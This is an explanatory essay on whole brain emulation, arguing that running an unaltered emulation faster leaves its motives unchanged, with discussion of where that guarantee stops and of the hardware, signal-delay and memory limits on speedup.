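# Running brain emulations faster without redesigning them

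## Brain emulation and the ways to enhance it

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain that reproduces its workings closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Popular writers usually call this mind uploading. No human emulation exists, but philosophers, neuroscientists and people who worry about artificial intelligence study the possibility because an emulated person would be software that its operator could copy, edit or move to a faster machine. Any of these might produce something more capable than a human being, though their effects on the person could differ greatly.

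### From a brain to a running model

Emulating a brain would begin with a scan. Technicians preserve a brain chemically after death, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. Software then traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram that records which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another).

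A connectome cannot compute anything until modellers add equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. In the simplest common equation, a neuron accumulates input, leaks some of it away, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and resets. Richer equations track the ion channels in the cell membrane, and plasticity rules strengthen or weaken synapses with use so that the model can learn. A scan does not show most of the numbers in these equations, so *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats recordings from living brains as no less necessary than the wiring. Finally, modellers run the model step by step, joined to a simulated body and surroundings that supply sights and sounds and turn motor signals into movement.

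Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches the original's outputs, while an emulation matches them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would contain the memory trace itself, or could report that there isn't one. Similarly, a simulation can repeat what a person wrote about their values, whereas an emulation would contain whatever made the person act on them.

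Bostrom, a philosopher, distinguishes three grades of emulation in *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014, chapter 2, p. 33). A high-fidelity emulation has the knowledge, skills and values of the original. A distorted one can do most of the same intellectual work but has some non-human dispositions. A generic one is more like an infant, able to learn but without the adult's memories. Bostrom thinks the first working emulation would quite likely fall short of high fidelity. Speeding up a distorted emulation does not remove its distortions, so any argument that a faster emulation preserves the person applies only to high-fidelity ones.

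### Faster, more numerous or different

Someone can get more from a high-fidelity brain emulation by running it on faster hardware, running more copies of it, or redesigning it. Each copy is a separate running instance that diverges from the first as their experiences differ. Redesign means any change to the brain model itself, such as adding neurons, altering parameters, or selecting among modified copies. An unaltered emulation keeps the structure, parameters and learning rules of the scanned model, but it still learns and remembers as a brain does.

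These options correspond to the forms of superintelligence in chapter 3 of Bostrom's book. Speed superintelligence (p. 53) is a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Faster hardware leads there directly, and Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation running on a fast computer. Collective superintelligence (p. 54) is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present group or system. Copying emulations supplies the members, but someone still has to organise them. Quality superintelligence (p. 56) is a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. Bostrom requires a gap at least as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, much of which he attributes to specific features of human brain architecture. On this account, redesigning the emulation is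 the natural route to quality superintelligence.

The match holds only for the direct effects of each operation, because Bostrom also argues (p. 58) that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others. A fast emulation, for example, could redesign itself given enough time.

Speed needs a measure. The speed factor, k, is the number of seconds of the emulation's experience that pass in one second on an outside clock, so k = 1 is human speed. Calendar time is time on clocks in the physical world. Subjective time is time as the emulation lives it, counted in steps of its brain model, and over any stretch at constant speed

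subjective time = k × calendar time.

If each step carries the modelled brain forward by d seconds and the computer completes n steps per calendar second, the emulation runs at k = n × d times human speed. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the computer needs 10,000 steps a second to match human speed and ten million to reach k = 1,000. An operator can also slow the emulation by setting k below 1, or pause it by setting k to zero. After a pause, the emulated person would notice only that the outside world had jumped ahead.

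The table gives the subjective time that fits into a calendar minute, day and year. It does not account for any limits that physics and hardware would place on this range.

| Speed factor | One calendar minute | One calendar day | One calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 10 minutes | 10 days | 10 years |
| k = 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 2.7 years | 1,000 years |
| k = 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | about 2,740 years | 1 million years |

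The claim under test is that speeding up an emulation preserves the human better than any other enhancement does. This could be true even if every enhancement did some damage.

### Why the claim matters for the arrival of AI

Much of the interest in brain emulation comes from people who fear that nobody will know how to give a very capable AI acceptable goals. An emulation would at least start out with a person's goals. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (pages 242 and 243), Bostrom lists three advantages that emulations might have over AI as the first form of human-level machine intelligence: people would better understand what such minds can and cannot do, the minds would inherit human motives, and the transition to superintelligence would be slower. He has doubts about each. The doubt about understanding bears directly on enhancement. We know from long experience of human beings what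 a digitised person can do as scanned, but not how that person would respond to modifications meant to raise their performance. Speeding up an emulation is appealing because it seems to avoid this problem by raising performance without modifying the mind.

Bostrom also describes (p. 244) a project that has a six-month lead in emulation technology and whose first emulations are cooperative, patient and concerned with safety. At a speedup of k = 100,000, these emulations could spend fifty thousand subjective years on the problem of controlling AI before any rival emulation appeared. For the plan to work, they must keep their original goals throughout that time and not decide to use their lead for something else.

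Other researchers share the hope in a weaker form. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they can cooperate and cope with unfamiliar situations. A detailed simulation of a human brain would aim to preserve all the properties that make people safe to live with. The researchers also point out that people wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and that a faithful copy would inherit these traits too. They prefer to copy selected features of the brain, and judge that simulating it in full biophysical detail is many years away and computationally very inefficient.

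Bostrom is lukewarm about trying to develop emulations before AI. The attempt might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying anyone's mind, and which he expects to be less safe than AI designed from first principles. Even if the attempt succeeded, there would still be a second dangerous step, from emulations to AI. He concludes (p. 244) that the emulation-first path should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about how biological humans would manage the arrival of AI by themselves.

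### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. By that standard, nobody has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any species. Recordings have come closest in the larval zebrafish, at about 80 per cent coverage, and the roundworm *C. elegans*, at about half. In mice, experimenters can record roughly a million neurons at once, about one per cent of the brain.

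Mapping has gone better. Researchers have complete connectomes of the worm and the adult fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest for humans covers about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has dropped from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, so reconstructing them all would cost trillions of dollars even at the zebrafish price, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images alone would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

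Teams have also run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large computer clusters, but these were feasibility tests that used simplified neurons and were not based on a scan of a person's brain. Inferring a neuron's behaviour from its shape and connections is a harder problem than scale, and nobody can do it yet. Researchers have had the wiring of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, but current models of it reproduce only specific behaviours.

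In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. Its chief executive's claim that the company had uploaded a fruit fly caused a stir. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

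Philip Shiu and colleagues published the brain model in 2024. They took the wiring from the fly connectome and gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the predicted cells in living flies, and some predictions held while others failed, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука recounts in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026).

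Eon added a virtual body, which produced much of the behavior. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons in the model, which then ran for 15 milliseconds. Software read a small, hand-picked set of neurons and converted their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers that other researchers had already trained then moved the legs. In a real fly, the legs are controlled by about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, none of which were in Eon's model. A short script that made the fly groom when it met dust, feed when it met sugar, and otherwise walk could have produced much the same video.

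Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed experimentally that a virtual fly can walk without a fly's brain. They connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon Systems, accepts that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". The company had already called it "still very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, responded by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria. The field has neither, so for now a lifelike video is weak evidence about the simulated brain behind it.

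In September, the Janelia Research Campus, with help from Google, released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. This one includes the ventral nerve cord, so modellers can now try to drive a virtual body through the fly's own wiring. Hobbyists soon connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most do not close the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single music track and made little use of what the fly saw.

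Two later projects use the term "digital twin" for software that predicts how a living system will behave. A Stanford initiative plans to train a digital twin of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about its usefulness and feasibility. In December the start-up Exin described a twin of one live mouse. The AI model Claude Opus 5 built it over three nights by predicting the animal's reactions to sights and sounds, testing those predictions and correcting itself. Exin's chief executive concedes in IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* that new kinds of stimulus remain very hard to predict, and the work has not been peer reviewed. In the terms of Zanichelli and colleagues, a model of this sort is a simulation, however accurate it becomes, because it matches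 outputs.

Expert forecasts give little reason to expect human emulations soon. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025. The survey asked about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance of a digital mind at 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to come from machine learning. Also, 89 per cent thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level in all areas. An emulation with experiences would count as a digital mind, so these answers imply that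 emulations would come after machine-learning minds and probably after AGI.

The survey deserves only moderate weight. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important, and that the 89 per cent may partly reflect confidence that AGI is near. Still, Bostrom also thought in 2014 that AI would probably come before emulation, because partial progress on emulation would teach people how to build AI. If AI does come first, emulated researchers will arrive too late to prepare for the first human-level AI, and could help at most with any more powerful systems that follow.

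## Why running faster should leave motives unchanged

The case for speeding up emulations will rest on the fact that a faster computer gets the same result from the same program. A tax program, for example, calculates the same bill on a new laptop as on an old one, only sooner. If an emulated person is a program, a faster machine should produce the same thoughts and choices in less time. Writers on emulation mostly assume this in a sentence or two. The reconstruction below spells out the steps to make it easier to see what the conclusion depends on and where it fails.

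### The state-and-input argument

At any moment the emulation has a state, s. This is a very long list of numbers: the voltage of every modelled neuron, the strength of every synapse, the level of each hormone in the model, and so on. At each step the computer takes the current state and whatever the senses deliver, the input u, and calculates the next state by a fixed rule F:

next state = F(current state, input), or s(n+1) = F(s(n), u(n)).

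F contains the neuron equations and the plasticity rules, so learning is part of what F does. Many brain models also draw random numbers, for example to imitate synapses that sometimes fail to pass on a signal. These numbers can count as part of the input.

If two runs start from the same saved state, one at k = 1 and the other at k = 1,000, and receive the same inputs and random numbers at the same steps, F gives them the same state at step 1. Because they match at step 1, F also gives them the same state at step 2, and so on for as long as the runs last. The speed factor is not part of F and only determines when each step happens on the outside clock. If each step advances the brain by d seconds, step n happens n × d / k seconds after the start. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, a decision that the person reaches at step 36 million is the same in both runs, but it comes after an hour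 at k = 1 and after 3.6 seconds at k = 1,000.

Motives are dispositions, which include what a person would do or regret in many situations that never arise. The state and F together determine what would follow from any input, so two runs that share both also share these dispositions.

This argument compares an emulation at one speed with the same emulation at another, so the emulation need not match the original brain spike for spike. Bostrom asks only that it capture enough of the brain's functional properties to do intellectual work (*Superintelligence*, p. 33).

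The argument requires the faster run to use the same F, and an engineer can easily break this condition by accident. An engineer can raise k either by computing more steps per calendar second or by making each step longer. Lengthening the steps from 0.1 milliseconds to 1 millisecond would make the emulation run ten times faster on the same computer. But it would also simulate the neurons more coarsely, so some spikes would come at different times or not at all. This would change F, which makes it a redesign even if nobody intended one.

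Rounding causes a subtler problem. Parallel computers may add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the last digits of the result. In a network as sensitive as a brain, these differences can grow until individual spikes no longer match. Two runs of the same emulation would then differ more like two ways the same person's day might have gone. This would probably leave motives unchanged, because living brains are noisy too and people keep their characters anyway, but that is a statistical claim that someone would have to test.

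Neuroscientists already make comparisons of this kind on a small scale. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) reviews simulations of a standard model of the cortex under a square millimetre of brain surface, with about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. Since 2018, teams have run this model on ordinary processors, graphics cards and purpose-built hardware, at speeds from twenty times slower than biology to twenty times faster. The review measures speed by the "real-time factor", which is wall-clock time divided by model time, or 1/k. A run counts as accurate if the statistics of its spikes agree with reference data. The model's overall activity therefore appears to stay the same across a 400-fold range of speeds.

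This is weak evidence about motives, because the accuracy test can miss large changes to the synaptic weights. Senk and colleagues report that the measured correlations stay identical when modellers replace all the weights with their mean value. A simulator can therefore save a lot of computer memory by storing one weight for a whole population of neurons, or by generating connections from pseudo-random numbers as needed. That may do no harm in a model of a generic patch of cortex. But in an emulated person, we would expect the individual weights to hold memories and acquired tastes, so an engineer who used this shortcut could erase them and still pass the test.

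### Whether experience keeps pace

The argument so far covers only the computation, not what a fast run would be like for the person living it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that subjective time grows in proportion to the speed of the computation. On their view, a computer that ran the same computation twice as fast would produce the same amount and kind of experience. This proposal depends on their substrate-independence thesis, that a system carrying out the right computations can have conscious experiences whatever it is made of. It also assumes that the two runs are the same computation, so the condition on F applies here too.

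The philosopher David Chalmers defends something close to the substrate-independence thesis in *Mind Uploading* (2014). He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every signal exactly as the originals did. The person would behave as before and report no change. If consciousness nevertheless disappeared, it would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade away while the person sincerely insisted that all was well. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe. He concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a good enough emulation would have it too. He assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do, which emulations of this kind require at any speed.

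Chalmers's artificial parts have to work alongside living neurons, however, so they run at the brain's own pace, and his thought experiment doesn't by itself cover a change of speed. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that began as a bioethics thesis, helps fill this gap. It starts from the "modest functionalist claim" that when a mind interacts with its surroundings, its conscious reactions accompany the brain's functional reactions. Suppose the operator changes an emulated person's speed while you are talking to them. If their experience did not change pace along with their brain functions, a sped-up person could answer your questions before experiencing any of the conversation, and a slowed-down person could experience the whole conversation before it took place.

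The essay also considers the objection that some process essential to our sense of time might be impossible to speed up. It replies that the likeliest obstacles, such as the speed of light, limit how fast a mind can run but not how slowly, and that it would be odd if human minds already ran exactly at the limit. In an emulation, moreover, the essential process is either in F, and speeds up with everything else, or already missing at k = 1.

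Someone who rejects all of this and thinks fast emulations would feel nothing can still accept the conclusion about choices, because the computer calculates the same choices whether or not they feel anything.

### A closed world

The clearest case is a person with no contact with the outside, such as an emulated woman living in a virtual house with a garden and a large library. The computer calculates the house and garden in the same steps as her brain, so they are part of the state, and no input comes from anywhere else. One night the operator raises k from 1 to 1,000.

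An emulated person couldn't tell that she was running faster if her simulated world sped up with her. Her kitchen clock and her heart both advance with the simulation's steps, so she still counts seventy beats to the minute, and an egg takes as long to boil as before. Sensing the change, or even wondering about it, would mean that her brain was in a different state from the one it would have been in at the original speed, and the states are the same at every step. She could live there for a thousand years, while one year passed outside, without finding any evidence of the change.

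Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) discusses a very similar case. Tiny probes record all of a woman's neural activity throughout her life. After her death, people rerun that life as a simulation, in less than an hour on some runs and over decades on others. The same experiences occur each time, and the subject cannot tell the difference. Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to make the common inference that the short lives contain as much happiness and suffering as the long ones. He argues that this inference relies on abstract models of computation that leave out how long each step takes, whereas conscious experience unfolds in time. A reader replying to Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the inference did not need computational theory, because one could instead imagine two identical brains going through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other.

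The objection does not apply to motives, whoever is right about welfare. An emulation represents time in the sense that matters for choosing, because each step stands for a definite fraction of a second, and a neuron that fires four milliseconds after its neighbour still does so by the model's own clock. Mogensen also argues that calling two lives indistinguishable means pairing up their moments, and that pairing them by subjective time begs the question about welfare. But pairing them by step seems fair for motives, because we want to know what Simone would do on hearing a given piece of news at a given point in her life, and the date on an outside calendar does not affect that.

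### What has to speed up with the brain

The closed world works because everything in it runs on one clock. The same requirement applies when we describe the brain by rates of change instead of steps. Suppose some quantity x in the brain or body normally changes at the rate f(x, u), where u is its input. To run the person k times faster, x must change at the rate k × f(x, u), and u must also arrive k times faster. The same k must multiply every rate, because a brain depends on the relative timing of its processes, and that timing changes if one of them lags.

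The table shows what would happen at k = 1,000 if the operator forgot one part of the arrangement.

| Left at the old rate | What the person would find |
|---|---|
| Body | An arm movement that used to take one second takes about 17 minutes, and corrections to balance come far too late |
| Hormones | A stress hormone that used to fall by half in an hour takes six weeks |
| Sleep cycle | A body clock with a 24-hour day brings night once every 2.7 years |
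| Senses | A camera that takes 30 pictures a second supplies a new one every 33 seconds, and a 440-hertz musical note becomes a 0.44-hertz pulse, far too low to hear |
| Surroundings | A cup that takes half a second to fall off a table takes more than eight minutes |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the world through a video camera. In the passage, which Tomasik (2011) quotes in *Sentience and clock speed*, the upload would see the external world slowed by a factor of a thousand. This would be strange for the person, but it changes only the input.

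Slow hormones would do more damage, because hormones are part of the model and directly affect what people want. The person in the table would be on edge for weeks after a single fright. A fast brain with slow glands is a different F, so speeding up only the cortex would be a redesign. This is easy to fix in a purely digital emulation by computing the glands and the body clock in the same loop as the neurons. A robot body or a real camera is harder to speed up.

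Engineers have already built small systems on this principle. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes BrainScaleS, a machine whose analogue circuits behave like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do. The circuits have much shorter time constants than biological neurons, so they run at ten thousand times biological speed. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) describes three demonstrations on the machine's successor that accelerated both the agent and its environment.

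The most detailed example is a virtual bee. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, took the circuit that bees are thought to use for finding their way home, cut it down to fit a prototype chip with 32 neurons, and ran it a thousand times faster than biology. A small digital processor on the same chip simulated the bee's body, senses and surroundings. The bee wandered at random for 50 milliseconds, equivalent to 50 seconds of flight, while the circuit kept track of the way home. The circuit then steered the bee back to its nest in about 50 milliseconds. The team chose the length of the flight to keep the relation between neural events and foraging biologically realistic.

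This is only an illustration, because nobody would say that 32 neurons have motives, and analogue circuits don't repeat themselves as exactly as digital ones. The team also tuned the connections by trial and selection over 320 generations of 15 bees, which took half an hour instead of the more than 11 days needed for flights in real time. Running the circuit faster didn't change the bee's rule for getting home, but the tuning did. In practice, emulations that are sped up may also be tuned, because fast hardware makes tuning so quick.

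### Where the guarantee stops

People would speed up an emulation to get work out of it, so they would have little use for one in a closed world. It would have to deal with the outside world, and the claim that its motives are intact could then mean several things. The argument supports some of these much more strongly than others.

Raising k does not immediately change the state or F, so at that moment the person still wants what they wanted before.

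Motives may still change over time, because F includes learning and people change with experience. In the same surroundings, a subjective year changes a fast emulation exactly as much as a slow one, but at k = 1,000 the fast emulation lives through a thousand subjective years in each calendar year. Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* noted in 1994 that differences in speed could produce great differences among uploads in age and experience. The surroundings will also differ, because news and replies from outside take longer to arrive in the emulation's subjective time, and the guarantee covers only runs with equal inputs.

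The same motive can have quite different effects when a person acts on it at a different speed. A cautious investor who buys one share every subjective minute will, at k = 1,000, place about 17 orders a second, which could move the price of a thinly traded share. Her trading is no longer careful, even though she wants to be careful as much as before. A project's sponsor who hears that speed-up preserves motives could easily mistake a guarantee about an emulation's motives at switch-on for a guarantee about its conduct.

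### Starting from acceptable motives

The safety case built on this reasoning belongs to a broader strategy that Bostrom calls augmentation (*Superintelligence*, chapter 9, p. 142). A project starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, instead of designing a motivation system from scratch, and enhances its abilities while trying to keep those motives from being corrupted. Augmentation could apply to emulations, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces and organisations, because these begin with human beings, but not to a newly written AI, which has no acceptable motives to start from. Bostrom expects the strategy to look more attractive as people lose hope of specifying good goals for an AI directly.

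Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made a version of the same case on the Extropy mailing list in June 2011. In *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?* (Sandberg, 2011), he argued that software based on brain emulation has human-like motives by default, and that running it faster or running more copies yields more brainpower, while upgrading the minds themselves would be slow. He called human motivation "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor", and noted that societies have long experience of getting unreliable people to work together. He was summarising two or three years of discussion at his institute and the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI. The post is therefore evidence that the view was current in a small circle, but it adds little independent support.

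Sandberg was answering Richard Loosemore, who thought that designers could potentially control the motivation of an artificial general intelligence but could not control that of an unmodified uploaded human at all. Both men expected an unmodified upload to keep its human motives. Sandberg found that reassuring because we know roughly what people are like, while Loosemore found it alarming because nobody could set those motives to anything better. The state-and-input argument can't settle their dispute, since it applies equally to good and bad motives.

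Bostrom worries that human motivation, which is complicated, evolved and poorly understood, might not survive a vast increase in cognitive power. He applies this worry to augmentation in general, but it applies much more strongly to redesign than to speed-up. If someone adds neurons to a brain that nobody fully understands, the effect on its values is unpredictable. Raising k makes the brain run faster without adding anything to it, so there is no new part that could corrupt its values, at least at switch-on. This is the best reason for treating speed-up as a special case.

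His other doubts apply fully to speed-up. The emulation might be distorted to begin with, and a sponsor would find it hard to get any guarantee about the finished system's motives. An AI with a mathematically well-specified design might even be easier to check. In chapter 14 (p. 242) he warns that capturing what a person values may require a very high-fidelity emulation. Even an emulation that captured those values perfectly might not be much safer, because people can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel.

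Running an emulation faster preserves whatever it captured, including any errors. Suppose the modellers get one of the brain's slow chemical signals slightly wrong, and the emulation of an even-tempered accountant flies into a rage about once a subjective month. Tests of her accounting would not reveal the fault. At k = 1, her colleagues would see a dozen outbursts a year and have weeks after each one to look for the cause. At k = 1,000, she would have one every 44 minutes. She would be no angrier by her own clock than at k = 1, but the people outside would have almost no time to respond.

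Because F doesn't depend on k, operators can look for such faults at human speed, where they can follow what is going on, and whatever they learn about the emulation remains true when they speed her up. However, a trial at human speed covers only as much subjective time as it lasts. At k = 1,000, an emulation would exceed the subjective time covered by a year-long trial in just under nine hours.

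## How fast an unaltered emulation could run

Speeding up an emulation leaves its motives unchanged only if the faster machine still computes the same F, so an engineer who wants a higher k has to run the same model on faster hardware. Spending more on hardware helps with the number of calculations, since ten computers can do ten times the work of one. It helps much less with signal delays, because signals take longer to cross a bigger machine.

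### How much computing a brain needs

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must include, so estimates of the computing power it needs vary enormously. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave estimates from 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second (FLOPS), for a model that lumps neurons into populations, to 10³⁰, for one that tracks clusters of proteins inside each cell. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) reports that Sandberg and Bostrom thought 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS most likely for an emulation at human speed.

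The table compares three of the roadmap's levels within that range to LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that leads the November 2026 TOP500 ranking with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS (TOP500, 2026).

| What the model tracks | FLOPS at k = 1 | FLOPS at k = 1,000 | LineShines needed at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes of simple neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ | about 455 |
| Voltages and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 10²⁵ | about 4.5 million |
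| The cell's small chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ | about 4.5 billion |

The lowest figure can be reconstructed from the number of synapses in a human brain. There are roughly 100 trillion, and updating each one every tenth of a millisecond takes 10¹⁸ updates a second. At the middle level, LineShine running at full speed would give the emulated person 19 seconds of experience per calendar day. At the highest level, it would give them about seven seconds per year. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, centred his estimate of the most likely level on detailed electrophysiology, the middle row, because the experts at the roadmap's workshop had leaned towards it.

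The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues does not narrow the range, and calls hardware requirements "radically uncertain". It works through two human-scale cases. One uses the simplest spiking neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after use. Even the second seems within reach of a cluster like xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOPS. However, both cases leave out long-term plasticity, so the emulated person could not form new memories. They also leave out glial cells and neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole populations of neurons. Including all this would take more computing power.

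AI companies now own far more hardware than that. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the two largest sites, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, together have the equivalent of 2.12 million H100s. On paper that is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, enough to run the simplest model at k = 2,000. The biggest known AI data centres are together equivalent to 15.8 million H100s, which could run a single ion-channel emulation at 1.6 times human speed. These figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, which is much less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic used for LineShine's score.

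The distance between data centres also limits how fast an emulation could run. Colossus 2 is in the Memphis area and Stargate Abilene is in Texas, over 900 kilometres away. A signal in optical fibre takes nearly five milliseconds to travel between them, which is longer than the fastest nerve signals take to cross a brain. An emulation split across the two sites would run at about human speed or slower, however many chips it had.

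### How far a signal can travel

If the model advances in steps of one millisecond, then at k = 1,000 the computer has one microsecond for each step, and in that time a signal in fibre travels about 200 metres. At k = 1,000,000 it has one nanosecond, and the signal travels 20 centimetres. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, which are more common, the distances shrink to 20 metres and two centimetres. The computer must also do the step's arithmetic in the same time, so the usable distances are even shorter.

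Real networks are slower than light in glass. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain, run on LineShine. It reports that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop through the machine's network. If every spike had to make such a hop within a one-millisecond step, k could not exceed about 930, even with infinitely fast processors.

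Most spikes can take longer to deliver. A real nerve signal needs time to travel, so a faithful model delays each spike by the right number of steps before it affects the target neuron. The computer can use that time to deliver the message. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average message is due 75.7 steps after the neuron fires, and the longest delay is 354 steps. Their software sends the urgent messages first and the others when the network has spare capacity, but every spike takes effect at exactly the step the model requires. This makes the simulation faster without changing F.

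Each connection therefore sets its own limit:

k ≤ delay in the brain ÷ delay in the machine.

At k = 1,000, a connection with a ten-millisecond delay leaves ten microseconds for the signal to arrive, enough to cross two kilometres of fibre. Neurons that sit close together set the tightest limits, but an engineer can put them on the same chip. This is harder for long connections. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in 1.25 milliseconds. Dividing that time by LineShine's 1.07 microseconds gives a k of just under 1,200, or less if the message has to make several hops. A brain spread across a present-day supercomputer could therefore run at most about a thousand times faster than a human one.

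Faster emulations need smaller machines. Bostrom's imagined safety project runs at k = 100,000. At that speed, the delay along the same fast nerve fibre shrinks to 12.5 nanoseconds, in which a signal can travel 2.5 metres through optical fibre. Even for the simplest model in the table, engineers would have to fit the computing power of about 45,000 LineShines into a space the size of a small bedroom.

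### Why memory may be the tighter limit

A processor must read a synapse's current state from memory before updating it. Each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes has two processors, and each processor's fastest memory delivers about four terabytes a second, so the whole machine can read about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ bytes a second. If each of 100 trillion synapses takes up four bytes and the program reads them all in every time step of a tenth of a millisecond, running at human speed requires reading 4 × 10¹⁸ bytes a second. LineShine's processors could perform one operation per synapse per step at twice human speed, but its memory would limit the emulation to about a twentieth of human speed.

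This imbalance has been growing. Every two years, peak computing speed has grown about threefold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They consider memory and interconnects, rather than processing power, the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

A program can avoid much of its memory traffic by reading a synapse only when a spike arrives there. If neurons fire once a second on average, it handles 10¹⁴ events a second instead of 10¹⁸ updates. For the simplest neurons this need not change F, because a formula gives the voltage at any moment between spikes, so the program can calculate it directly. Neurons with detailed ion channels are harder to treat this way, since their voltages and channels change continuously. The savings also shrink when many neurons fire at once. And because the targets of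 a spike are scattered through memory, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Feng and colleagues already use this approach, along with several ways of fetching data early, and their simulation sustained 24.44 petaflops (2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS), about one per cent of the nodes' theoretical peak.

Adding nodes increases total memory bandwidth but does not make any single read faster. At a speedup of k = 1,000, a simulated step of a tenth of a millisecond takes 100 nanoseconds of real time, roughly the time a computer needs to fetch one number from ordinary main memory. Beyond that speed, the state of each synapse has to be stored right beside the circuit that uses it, as it is in a brain.

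### What engineers have built so far

Neuromorphic chips have this arrangement. They include BrainScaleS, which runs at ten thousand times biological speed, and the 32-neuron prototype that flew the virtual bee at a thousand times biological speed. But the circuit layout of such analogue chips largely fixes their neuron equations, which might not fit a person's brain. The largest digital neuromorphic system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about one synapse for every 780 in a human brain.

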